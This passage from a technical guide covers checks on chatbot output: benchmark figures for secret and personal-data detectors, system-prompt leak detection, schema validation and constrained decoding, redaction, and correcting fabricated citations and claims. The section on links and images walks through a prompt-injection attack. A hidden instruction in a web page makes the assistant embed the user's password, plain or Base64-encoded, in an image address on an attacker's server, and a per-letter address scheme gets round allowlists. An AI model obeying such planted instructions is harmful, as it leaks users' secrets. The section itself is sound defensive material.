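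Asking the issuer whether a key is live doesn't suit an answer that somebody is waiting for, because it adds a call to an outside service. It also doesn't work for many internal passwords, which have no issuer. It seems better to mask the key at once and ask the issuer afterwards. Someone has to revoke the key if it's live, and the developer needs to find out how it reached the answer even if it's dead.

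### How accurate secret scanners are

Most published tests use source code or web pages rather than chatbot answers. The rows below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the tools.

| Detector | Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SecretSifter | 194 credentials exposed by web applications | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| Gitleaks | Two sets, each with 400 credentials | 100% | 80% and 90% |
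| TruffleHog | The same two sets | – | 60% on both |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Credentials in source code, scored by token | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o, given examples | 3,000 strings from source code, half of them secrets | 93.3% | 94.7% |

The number of false alarms a scanner raises depends heavily on what it scans. Gitleaks raised none on the 700 harmless strings in the boundary tests, but *Argus* (2025) reports that it raised 635 on ten popular code repositories, where TruffleHog raised 370. The SecretSifter figures come from *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), which compares nine scanners. SecretFinder, also in that comparison, raised 1,402 false alarms, about seven for every real credential in the test. The strings that the reviewers counted as false alarms included hashes that software generates when it builds a web page.

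The scores also depend on what counts as a secret. In a related test set of 198 values, *SecretSifter* (2026) includes 40 identifiers that aren't secrets on their own. It includes them because an attacker may need them to use a secret that leaked alongside them.

The GPT-4o row comes from *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025). They started from 97,479 strings that 761 patterns had flagged in public code, of which 15,084 (about 15%) were real secrets. A language model was then given each string with 200 characters of surrounding code and judged whether it was a real secret. This is a sensible design for an output check because the model reads only what the patterns have flagged.

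But half the strings in the test were secrets, which raises the measured precision. If only 15% were secrets, as in the original data, the earlier formula would put GPT-4o's precision at about 72% instead of 93%. Without examples in the prompt, its precision was 82% in the test and would be 46% at the original rate. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for the task did much better. It caught 1,463 of 1,500 secrets and wrongly flagged only four of 1,500 harmless strings, which would give a precision of about 98% at the original rate. It took about 0.19 seconds per string on a single graphics card.

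Even that model may catch few weak passwords. It classified a login with the hard-coded password "password" as harmless, and Rahman and colleagues count that as correct because the string lacks the complexity of a typical secret.

Privacy Filter is a small, free model that labels secrets and personal data. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 70.8% of secrets when a phrase identifying the secret came first, 41.6% when the phrase came afterwards, and 36.1% when there was no such phrase. The 96.5% in the table therefore probably won't carry over to a chatbot that gives a password with no introduction. The model can also mistake hashes and sample keys for real secrets.

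### How accurate personal-data detectors are

Hsu and Berlin of Cisco compared their own small detector with three others. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged any given type of data in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then measured recall on separate synthetic texts in eight languages.

| Type of data | Cisco detector | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | Privacy Filter |
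|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| E-mail address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | – |
| Passport number | 96.7% | – | 82.5% | – |
| Driving licence number | 90.9% | – | 72.3% | – |
| Social security number | 92.3% | 49.4% | – | – |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% | – |

The false-positive limit applies to each type separately, so a service that checks for all 12 types the Cisco detector covers could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations. If one answer in 1,000 contained a card number, about half of the detector's card-number flags would be wrong.

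A detector's measured performance depends as much on the test set's labels as on the detector. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the test set by the same rules they used in training, which require some evidence of what a number is. The original labels counted "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that doesn't mention passports. For the same output, the Cisco detector's recall on social security numbers is 92.3% under the new labels and 23.7% under the original ones.

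Detection rates also vary widely by language. For card, social security and tax numbers together, the Cisco detector found 97% to 100% in six European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA GLiNER's rate ranged from 88% in Italian to 41% in Hindi. For Privacy Filter, de Bourcy and colleagues report 95.6% recall in English when a clue comes first, and between 71.5% and 82.1% in 11 other languages. The English figure may be too high, because another table in the model card gives 86.3% for what appear to be the same 1,181 examples.

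Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, reports far worse results for some scripts, with F1 scores of 0.03 for Ukrainian and 0.04 for Persian. OpenAI's own figures are 0.895 for Russian and 0.878 for Arabic. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Uppala's scores cover only people's names in encyclopaedic and news text, and OpenAI trained the model to flag only *private* individuals. Some of the misses may therefore be by design. Across five English datasets of personal data, the model's average F1 was 0.78 for e-mail addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names.

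On a data set of medical questions, Uppala measured a recall of 81.8% and a precision of only 32.4%. The low precision is again partly due to the labels. According to de Bourcy and colleagues, they cover only information about the person asking, so correctly detecting someone else's name counts as an error. After de Bourcy and colleagues trained the model on a tenth of the data set's training examples, precision and recall both reached 96%.

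Presidio often misses the most sensitive information, which often has no fixed format. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. On the most sensitive types, such as religion, health and criminal offences, Presidio's recall was 7%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Vats and colleagues warn that synthetic records may state a person's religion or illness unusually clearly, so the gap may be smaller on real text.

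Presidio also scored zero on the 23 card numbers in *PIIBench* (2026), even though it has a detector for them. This may be because the detector applies the Luhn test, which made-up numbers often fail.

A service should decide whether to favor recall or a low false-positive rate based on the data it handles. In its Russian-language benchmark, *GLiNER Guard* (2026) prioritizes recall where real personal data is likely and a low false-positive rate elsewhere.

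### System prompts in other words

Suppose a shop's system prompt contains the instruction "Never offer a discount above 15% without a manager's approval." A check can measure a leak by overlap, the share of the prompt's three-word sequences that appear in the answer. This instruction has ten words, so it has eight such sequences. An answer that copies it scores 8 out of 8. An answer that says "I can take up to 15% off; anything more needs a manager" reveals the same rule but scores 0, as does a French translation.

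A judging model can catch both if it receives the prompt and the answer and checks whether the answer reveals any confidential instruction. It has to distinguish revealing a rule from following it, as the assistant does when it says "I can offer you 10%". It must also be told which parts of the prompt are confidential. A system prompt often includes opening hours, which the assistant is supposed to repeat but an overlap check would flag.

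To save money, a developer can call the judge only when a user asks about the assistant's instructions. High overlap is a worse trigger because the judge would then never check a paraphrase. NVIDIA's longer sample prompt for checking *inputs* covers requests for "system prompt text", but its counterpart for outputs doesn't mention system prompts, so a developer who uses the output prompt should add a condition about them. Passwords and anything else that would do real damage if leaked shouldn't be in the system prompt at all.

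### Links and images that carry data out

An answer can also leak a secret to someone outside the conversation. Suppose an assistant summarises a web page that contains a hidden instruction to add an image to the answer. The image's address is on the attacker's server and ends in `?d=bluebird7`, where `bluebird7` is the user's password. The chat window requests that address to load the image, without the user clicking anything, and the attacker reads the password in the server's log. An ordinary link can leak the password the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

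A search for known secrets would find "bluebird7" in the address, but the attacker can ask the model to encode the secret first. In Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, it becomes `Ymx1ZWJpcmQ3`. The check can decode Base64, but not every code an attacker might invent.

Checking where the address leads is more reliable. The check finds every link and image in the draft and removes any address whose server isn't on an approved list. It has to compare the whole server name, because an attacker can put a trusted company's name at the front of their own. The list also needs care, because an approved server that forwards requests elsewhere could still leak the data.

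A research assistant that cites the open web can't limit its links to a short list of servers. It could allow only addresses that appeared, character for character, in the search results or the user's messages, because an address with stolen data added to it wouldn't match any of them. An attacker could get round this by planting a separate address for each letter of the alphabet and having the model include the ones that spell out the data. Images are a greater risk than links because they load without a click, so the simplest defence is not to load images from outside servers.

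## Checking the shape of structured output

Malformed output is the easiest of the four faults to detect, but a schema check alone would still pass the hotel booking for 30 nights instead of 3.

### Three levels of validity

Suppose a guest asks the hotel chain's assistant for two nights in Leeds from 12 November, and the model returns this record in JSON, a common text format for data:

```json
{"city": "Leeds", "arrive": "2026-11-12", "leave": "2026-11-10", "nights": 2}
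```

The record *parses*, meaning a standard JSON reader can split it into fields and values. A missing bracket would prevent that. The record also *fits the schema*, which requires a city, two dates and a whole number of nights. But the values don't *make sense together*, because the guest leaves two days before arriving.

JSON Schema can also list a field's permitted values and set limits such as "at least 1", but it can't compare one date with another. The developer has to write ordinary code to check that the departure comes after the arrival and that the number of nights matches the dates.

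Some records pass all of these tests and are still wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a model that turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a valid calendar entry lasting 180 minutes. Some meetings do last three hours, so no rule about the record alone would catch the error. The check has to compare the record with the request, just as a support check compares a claim with its source.

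Wrong values are now much more common than wrong formats. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 text passages, each with a question and a schema. For 19 of the models, fewer than 2% of answers failed to parse, and the median model's answers fitted the schema 97.5% of the time. But the best model got only 83.0% of the values right. GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema in 99.97% of cases, but the whole record was right in only 48.6%.

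The scoring was strict, so the true error rate is probably lower. "USA" counted as wrong if the answer key had "United States", and a correct list counted as wrong if its items were in a different order. A record that failed the schema also scored zero for its values, which exaggerates the differences between models. GPT-OSS-20B scored 69.3% on values, but that works out at about 81% for the records that fitted the schema, close to GPT-5.4's 83%.

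### Constrained decoding

An application can also prevent format errors while the model is writing. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *constrained decoding*, a program called a grammar engine keeps track of the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest:

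$$q(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\alpha} \quad\text{for permitted tokens,}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's own probability for token $t$ and $\alpha$ is the total probability of all the permitted tokens.

Suppose the model has written `"nights":` and gives a 60% probability to a quotation mark (the start of "three"), 30% to the digit 3 and 10% to the digit 2. The schema requires a whole number, so the engine rules out the quotation mark as the next token. The two digits total 40%, and dividing each probability by 0.4 gives 75% for 3 and 25% for 2.

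Constrained decoding works well on simple schemas. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Each model produced between 11 and 14 records that fitted the schema without constraints, and all 14 with them. The delay depends on the engine. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took between 2.0 and 4.9 seconds on average.

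Validating the finished record works with any model, whereas constrained decoding needs access to the model's probabilities or a provider that offers the feature. Validation can also apply rules that a grammar can't express, such as comparing dates. But it only finds errors, and the application then has to fix them.

A developer who uses constrained decoding should still validate the result, because engines support only parts of JSON Schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested engines on thousands of real schemas. The table shows the share of schemas for which each system produced a valid record.

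| Schemas | No constraints | Guidance | XGrammar | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| GitHub, easy | 65% | 86% | 79% | 29% |
| GitHub, medium | 38% | 69% | 52% | 12% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 28% | 9% |

The results in the first three columns come from a model with only 1 billion parameters, so a stronger model would do better without constraints. OpenAI's figures are low mostly because its system rejected schemas. It accepted only 9% of the hard ones, but every record it produced for those was valid. XGrammar rejected fewer schemas but sometimes enforced them incompletely. In an official test suite with 45 groups of features, it let through invalid records in 38 groups, while Guidance did so in one. These results are from January 2025, and the engines have probably improved since.

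### What a guarantee of shape leaves open

Constrained decoding can force a model to fill in a field but can't make it write anything useful there. One of Chavan's tasks required two function calls, a web search and an e-mail. The smallest model made only the search, and the record was valid because the schema accepted a single call. A stricter schema would have forced a second call, but perhaps not a sensible one. Another model made both calls, but its e-mail read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

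The output can also stop too early. Providers limit the length of an answer, and a record that reaches the limit ends without its closing brackets, even if every token before that was permitted. In such cases, OpenAI's API returns "length" as the finish reason, and a forum user in *Web Search Completion Cuts Off Response and ignores structured outputs* recommends checking the finish reason first.

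OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a 2024 model's output matched the schema in 100% of the company's own tests. When Singh and colleagues asked providers to enforce the schema in tests on 115 meeting transcripts, the share of GPT-5.4's records that passed fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 86.0% to 95.6%. They don't explain the drop, though their limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut off some answers. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that enforced output is always valid.

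If the engine permits only tokens that fit the booking schema, the model can't refuse by writing "I can't help with that", because the record has to start with a bracket. It might instead put the refusal in the city field, which accepts any text, or invent a booking. OpenAI's API avoids this by returning refusals in a separate value that code can detect. With other systems, the developer can add an alternative record format for refusals and errors. Fields should also accept an empty value when the information may be missing, since a model that has to supply an e-mail address will probably make one up.

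### Whether constraints make answers worse

Researchers disagree about how much a required format harms the content. Ray tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 calendar requests. The model always produced valid records, whether Ray enforced the format or only asked for it in the prompt, but enforcement reduced the share of correct records from 91.5% to 48.0%. Ray tested only one model with one schema, and 102 of the 104 incorrect records under enforcement had only the duration wrong, so the cause may be specific to that field.

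In a broader test of three small models, enforcement cut the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%, but the share of answers that were both correct and in a valid record fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. A program can't use a correct answer in a broken record, so the two methods were almost equally useful.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) attribute wrong answers under constrained generation to the way the engine rules out tokens. They asked a model to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ and return a record with a single answer field. Under constraints, it answered 27, the value of $2x-1$, instead of 14, the value of $x$. They argue that a model about to write "The answer is" gives an opening bracket very little probability, and that forcing a series of unlikely tokens distorts what comes next.

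When Reddy and colleagues had the model write a draft without constraints and then convert it into a record under constraints, it answered 14. Across six models and four test sets, drafting first raised the share of correct, valid answers from 32.9% to 43.5%. But the draft also gives the model space to work through the problem, which a single answer field doesn't, so the improvement doesn't prove that the forced tokens caused the errors.

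In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured separately how asking for a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. In six models that anyone can download, asking reduced accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing reduced it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost nothing on average when the prompt only asked for a format. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points in mathematics when the system enforced the data format XML, because it wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Enforcing JSON didn't have this effect.

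On the other side, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that constraints can't do harm under certain conditions. The engine divides the probability of each permitted token by $\alpha$, which is never more than 1. If the correct record $y$ fits the schema, its probability therefore changes from $P(y)$ to

$$P_C(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t \alpha_t} \ge P(y).$$

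The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, and it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure. It doesn't rule out the loss that Lee and colleagues measured when they asked for a format in the prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues found that constraints generally helped in tests that matched the prompt and format. The most reliable gains, of up to 17.4%, came from limiting the permitted values, such as to exactly four letters. Geng and colleagues also found improvements of up to about 4 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. Guidance did best on their benchmark, which they published through the Guidance project's own code repository. The other engines also matched or beat unconstrained output.

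Researchers on both sides recommend letting the model reason before it has to produce the record. Lee and colleagues had the model answer in free-form text, then used a second call to format the answer. This was significantly more accurate than a single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a single call in which constraints start only after the reasoning, which avoids the second call. If the reasoning has to go in the record, its field should come before the answer field, because the model writes the fields in order.

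### Repairing a malformed record

An application can use fixed code to correct some errors, such as by removing a sentence that the model put before the record, deleting a stray comma, adding a missing bracket or changing the text "3" to the number 3. These repairs are fast and need no further call to the model. Adding a bracket is risky, however, if the output was cut off. Suppose a hotel booking lists four guests, but the output stops after the second name. If code closes the brackets, the record parses and may fit the schema, but the hotel expects two people instead of four. Code should therefore add brackets only when the finish reason shows that the model had finished writing.

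For other errors, the application can send the record back to the model with the validator's message, such as "nights must be a whole number, but the value is 'three'". A specific message identifies what to correct, whereas repeating the same prompt at the lowest randomness setting will usually produce the same mistake. The application should validate the record again after any repair or later change, since redaction, for example, can break a valid record.

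Retries seem very effective if failures are independent. If each attempt has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that three attempts all fail is $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%, about one request in 8,000. The retries add only about 5% to the number of calls.

But some requests fail on every attempt, for example because the schema contains contradictory rules or the full record can't fit within the length limit. Suppose 1% of requests always fail for such reasons, and the other 99% fail about 4% of the time by chance. The first attempt still fails about 5% of the time, but retries help much less than they would if all failures were due to chance.

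| Attempts | Still failing if all failures are independent | Still failing if 1% of requests always fail |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

After three attempts, the failure rate is about 80 times what it would be if the attempts failed independently. Chavan's results suggest that recurring failures are common in small models, since the format errors persisted across repeated samples and three randomness settings.

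A developer can detect the problem by measuring how often the second attempt fails. If failures are independent, the rate will be 5% again, but in the example it is about 23%. After two or three failures, the application should reject the record, return an error to the receiving program and log the schema for someone to inspect. As Ray points out, retries also don't fix a valid record with wrong values, because the validator finds no error.

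### Valid output that is dangerous to the receiving program

A field that accepts any text can hold text that another program treats as an instruction. For example, the model could copy a `<script>` tag from a malicious message into a special requests field in the guest's record. The record would still be valid, but the script may run when a staff member opens the booking in a browser.

The usual defence is *escaping*, which means rewriting special characters so that the receiving program treats them as plain text. For a web page, `<` becomes `&lt;`, and the browser displays the tag instead of running it. Each destination needs its own method:

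- For a database, the application should use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the values separately. A quotation mark in the name O'Brien then can't end the value early and turn the rest into a command.
- For a command line, it should start the program directly and pass each value as a separate argument, so that a semicolon can't start a new command.
- For a spreadsheet, it should store values as text, because a cell that begins with an equals sign may run as a formula.

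Escaping works best at the point where the text enters the receiving program, using that program's standard library. If an output check escaped everything for the web, the database would store the name O'Brien as `O&#39;Brien`. Blocking suspicious characters is no better, since it would reject the name.

Escaping doesn't help when the application is supposed to run what the model writes, such as a database query or a shell command, because a valid command can still delete every booking. Where possible, the application should limit the model to a short list of actions, such as "book" and "cancel", which the schema can enforce. If the model has to write free-form commands, the account that runs them should have only the permissions the task needs, so that a command to delete the bookings fails even if it passes every check.

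## Redacting or rewriting the faulty part

Code can often repair a malformed record because the schema specifies what belongs in each field. There is no such specification for what should replace a leaked name, an unsupported claim or a fabricated citation, so the application has to decide how much of the answer to change. It can redact the faulty part or have a program or a model rewrite it.

### Four ways to redact a name

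Suppose a debt charity's assistant drafts this invented sentence for someone who has no right to know the names:

> Maria Lopez lent Anna Berg £400 in March, and Berg repaid Lopez in May.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | lent £400 in March, and repaid in May. |
| Typed placeholder | [NAME] lent [NAME] £400 in March, and [NAME] repaid [NAME] in May. |
| Consistent pseudonym | Person A lent Person B £400 in March, and Person B repaid Person A in May. |
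| Realistic substitute | Julia Stone lent Emma Reed £400 in March, and Reed repaid Stone in May. |

Deletion gives away the least, but it breaks the grammar, and the reader can't tell how many people were involved.

The placeholders show that names are missing. But all four look the same, so the reader can't tell whether the borrower or somebody else repaid the lender.

Replacing names with pseudonyms such as "Person A" preserves who did what. The software has to recognise that "Lopez" and "Maria Lopez" are the same person. If it misses a single "Lopez", the reader may be able to work out who Person A is throughout the answer. Someone who collects many answers could also build a profile of Person A, so the application should assign new pseudonyms in each conversation.

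The realistic substitute reads best, and a real name that the detector missed is hard to pick out among invented ones. But the reader can't tell that the name was changed and may go looking for Julia Stone, who may well exist. Substitutes therefore suit test data better than answers. For a human reader, pseudonyms seem the best default, and a placeholder is enough when there is only one name.

### What the surrounding text gives away

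Masking a name doesn't hide someone's identity if the rest of the sentence could only describe one person. Anyone who lives on the island can identify "[NAME], who runs the island's only pharmacy and has depression".

Ordinary details can also identify someone when combined. Suppose one person in 100 in a town of 40,000 is a nurse, and one in 80 was born in 1979. If the two details are unrelated, about five people fit both. If one person in 50 has twins, adding that the nurse has twins will usually leave only one candidate. A detector that looks for names and numbers won't catch this, because each detail is harmless by itself.

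The user's question can also reveal a redacted name. If someone asks "What is Tom Hale's diagnosis?" and the check changes "Tom Hale has diabetes" to "[NAME] has diabetes", the answer still reveals his diagnosis. Here the application should redact the diagnosis instead of the name. In other cases it can make the details less specific, for example by changing "a nurse born in 1979 who has twins" to "a health worker in her forties".

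If a filter replaces a nine-character password with nine asterisks, an attacker can learn the password's length, so every mask should be the same length.

### Masks in records and code

A mask that a person understands can still break a program that reads the output. If the schema for a hotel booking checks the format of e-mail addresses, `[EMAIL]` will fail the check. A realistic fake address would pass, but the hotel might then send the guest's confirmation to a stranger. An empty value is safer if the schema allows one. If the program needs the real address and isn't allowed to have it, the application should reject the record.

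In a configuration file, the check can replace a leaked key with `"YOUR_KEY_HERE"`. The quotation marks keep the file readable to the program, and the developer can see from the wording what to fill in.

Masking a key doesn't make it safe to keep using. If a reader has already seen the key, only revoking it will help, which means the issuer cancels it and the developer installs a new one. Revoking it is also sensible when the mask hid it in time, because other copies may remain in the conversation or in logs.

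### Faults without clear edges

A false claim often lacks the clear boundaries of a leaked key. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for locating hallucinated passages, tested a prompted detector on 10,066 passages that people had marked. The detector's selections overlapped with 7,542 of them (75%), but the edges were often wrong. Selections that were too long included 23 extra words on average, and those that were too short missed 31.

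That is roughly the length of a sentence, so deleting exactly the text the detector selects can remove a sound claim or leave half of a faulty one. It's safer to split the answer into claims first, as a support check does, and redact whole claims.

Other claims may depend on the one the check removes. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes a test in which three models each answered 200 factual questions. In 128 of the 600 answers, the model stated a wrong fact and then built at least one more claim on it. A small 7-billion-parameter model gave 87 of the 128, so the problem is probably less common in stronger models. Still, after deleting a claim, the check should look for later sentences that relied on it.

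### The claim behind a deleted citation

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Cheap river gauges read 4 cm too high in hot weather (Okafor and Lindqvist, 2021)", citing the invented paper from the earlier example. The check finds that the paper doesn't exist and deletes the reference, so the reader now sees the same claim without a citation.

Deleting a fabricated citation but keeping its claim makes the text worse in one respect, because it removes the only sign that the claim had no source. A careful reader could have looked up the reference and discovered that it was fake, but the edited sentence looks like common knowledge.

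The application can instead remove the claim along with the citation. This is the safest choice if someone might act on the claim, for example by adjusting a flood warning. The application also has to remove anything that follows from the claim, such as advice to subtract 4 cm in summer.

It can also keep the claim and add a note such as "We found no source for this figure." The claim may still be true, since a model can learn a fact correctly and invent the reference for it. A note like this suits background information that the reader can check or do without.

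The third option is to find a real source and reword the claim to fit it. The search should use the claim, because searching for the fake title will at best turn up papers with similar titles. If the search finds a study in which one model of gauge read 1 cm too high above 35°C, the reworded sentence has to give that figure and specify the gauge model and temperature range. If the original sentence were left unchanged, the new citation would be real but wouldn't support it.

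This option takes the most work, and a search for support can find the one study that supports a claim and miss five that don't. The search should therefore also look for evidence against the claim.

### Correcting a reference from a database record

If the cited work exists and only its details are wrong, a program can copy the right ones from a database. To study how often this is possible, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, had two annotators look for the work behind each of 423 faulty citations from research manuscripts. The annotators traced 252 (60%) to a single real work, and in 185 of those, only the listed authors were wrong. The other 171 citations had no unique match, so there was no record to copy.

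A correction tool therefore has to recognise when to leave a reference uncorrected. With web search alone, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered about 194 of the 252 traceable works. But it handled only 53 of the 171 untraceable citations correctly, and either accepted the others as real or supplied a source that the evidence didn't support. CiteAnchor used the same model, but it checks each field separately and proposes a source only if exactly one fits. It recovered only 158 of the traceable works, but correctly flagged 158 of the untraceable citations and left them without a source.

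CiteAnchor's results are better for an output check, because a missed correction leaves a flag that a person can follow up, while a wrong one gives the reader a false reference that seems to have passed a check. Wrong corrections are a greater danger with a weaker model. OpenResearcher-30B, searching the web without CiteAnchor, proposed sources for about 156 of the traceable citations and got only 17 right.

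*citecheck* (Lee, 2026) describes a tool that looks up each reference in sources such as PubMed, Crossref and arXiv, and separates corrections that are safe to apply from ones that need a person's review. It shows a preview before changing anything. If a preprint and a journal version disagree, it can leave the entry for a person to settle. Lee reports 47 passing software tests but no large test of accuracy, so it isn't clear how often the corrections are right.

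*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), a different tool with the same name, labels faulty references but doesn't correct them. A "minor" fault is a real paper cited with wrong details, which a program could correct from a record, and a "major" fault is a reference with no matching paper. On 792 test citations, the F1 score was 98.3 for major faults and 81.7 for minor ones, so the faults that a program could correct were harder to recognise.

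In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch measured the effect of correcting references from database records. They first asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for references to 931 papers. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. A tool called clibib then fetched a database record for each paper. The model received both the reference and the record, with instructions to use the record's values if the titles matched.

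This raised the share of correct fields to 91.5% and the share of fully correct references to 78.3%, but broke 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. By those rates, the models fixed about 13 fields for every one they broke. When GPT-5 and Claude instead searched the web and called clibib in a single process, they fixed 1,277 fields and broke 592, about two fixed for every one broken.

Rao and Callison-Burch credit the improvement to separating the search from the revision. But the two-step version also started its lookup from the paper's address, DOI or title in the test data, while in the single process the model had to find the paper itself. Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to build much of the answer key. A live check has neither advantage, so its gains would probably be smaller.

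The correction also depends on fetching the right record. The two-step version rejects a record unless the two titles are similar enough. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the titles, without common words such as "in", the similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

and a score of 0.3 is enough. "Thermal drift in low-cost river gauges" has six such words, counting "low" and "cost" separately, and "Thermal drift in pressure gauges" has four. They share three out of seven distinct words, so $J = 3/7$, or 0.43, and the record for the wrong paper passes. The model then has to notice that the titles differ. An output check that corrects references without a person's review should use a much stricter threshold and compare the authors as well.

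### Revising a claim against evidence

Revising a false claim takes more judgment because there is no database record to copy the correction from. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) was an early system for this. A language model writes questions about the answer, a search engine retrieves documents for those questions, and the model edits whatever the documents contradict. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) notes that RARR makes minimal edits to the answer.

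The questions a model generates to check an answer can be irrelevant. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the answer explained why Mount Rainier is dangerous, but the model asked how tall the mountain is. The paper's system, FIDES, splits the answer into separate facts and searches for each one.

RARR and FIDES were scored on how well the retrieved evidence supported each answer, before and after editing. On one set of questions with GPT-3.5, editing raised RARR's score from 0.508 to 0.556 and FIDES's from 0.665 to 0.681, so FIDES was well ahead before any editing. On another set, editing lowered FIDES's score slightly, from 0.801 to 0.799. These are old models, but the results suggest that finding the right evidence matters more than editing.

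Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared rewriting with simpler repairs. They split 916 answers that a detector had flagged into 7,926 claims and checked each claim against the source. The last column of the table shows the share of answers that Llama 3.1, used as a judge, still labeled faulty.

| Action on a claim that fails the check | Claims kept | Answers still judged faulty |
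|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete it | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text, or delete it if that fails | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it, or fall back on the two actions above | 79.3% | 70.5% |

One claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the possible 15-year term. Deleting the claim lost both details, while rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" kept the supported one. Replacing a claim with a sentence from the source could go badly wrong. The program replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming", and that claim is counted as kept in the table.

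The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. All three judging models put the repairs in the same order, but Llama flagged as faulty 78% of the unrepaired answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't test whether readers found the repaired answers useful, and a system could do very well on the last column by deleting nearly everything.

The system also changed text that was not faulty. Only 40% of the claims that failed the check overlapped with a passage the annotators had marked as unsupported, and the system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers.

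### When rewriting does more harm than good

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid tracked individual claims through answering, checking and rewriting in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026). GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model checked each claim against European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that failed. The check then ran again, for up to three rounds of correction.

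A doctor confirmed 59 distinct hallucinations among the flagged claims. Of these, 38 were corrected, and eight remained in a weaker, more defensible form. The checker also wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors. The rewriter was told to fix the claim, and changing a correct claim could only leave it correct or make it wrong.

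These counts allow a rough estimate of how precise a detector must be before rewriting helps. Let $P$ be the detector's precision, $c$ the share of truly faulty claims that rewriting fixes, and $h$ the share of sound claims that it breaks. Rewriting removes more errors than it adds if

$$P\,c > (1-P)\,h, \quad\text{or}\quad P > \frac{h}{c+h}.$$

Here $c$ is $38/59$, or 0.64, and $h$ is $15/75$, or 0.20, so the break-even precision is about 24%. The invented detector near the start, whose flags were right 27% of the time, is only just above that. The estimate treats all errors as equally bad. In medicine, turning correct advice into wrong advice may be worse than leaving an existing error, and the detector would then have to be more precise.

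Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, counting only claims that the checker still flagged at the end. Those claims included 49 genuine errors, and correction had introduced 17 of them. The doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted and found five wrong. From this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong (range 95 to 963). The true share of answers with an error is therefore probably well above 1.7%.

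### Asking the model to try again

The simplest rewrite is to tell the model that its answer contains errors and ask it to correct them. The model gets no new evidence, so it relies on the same memory that produced the error. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites tests on reasoning tasks in which retrying without outside feedback could leave errors in place or add new ones. The model may, for example, replace an invented case name with another plausible-looking name.

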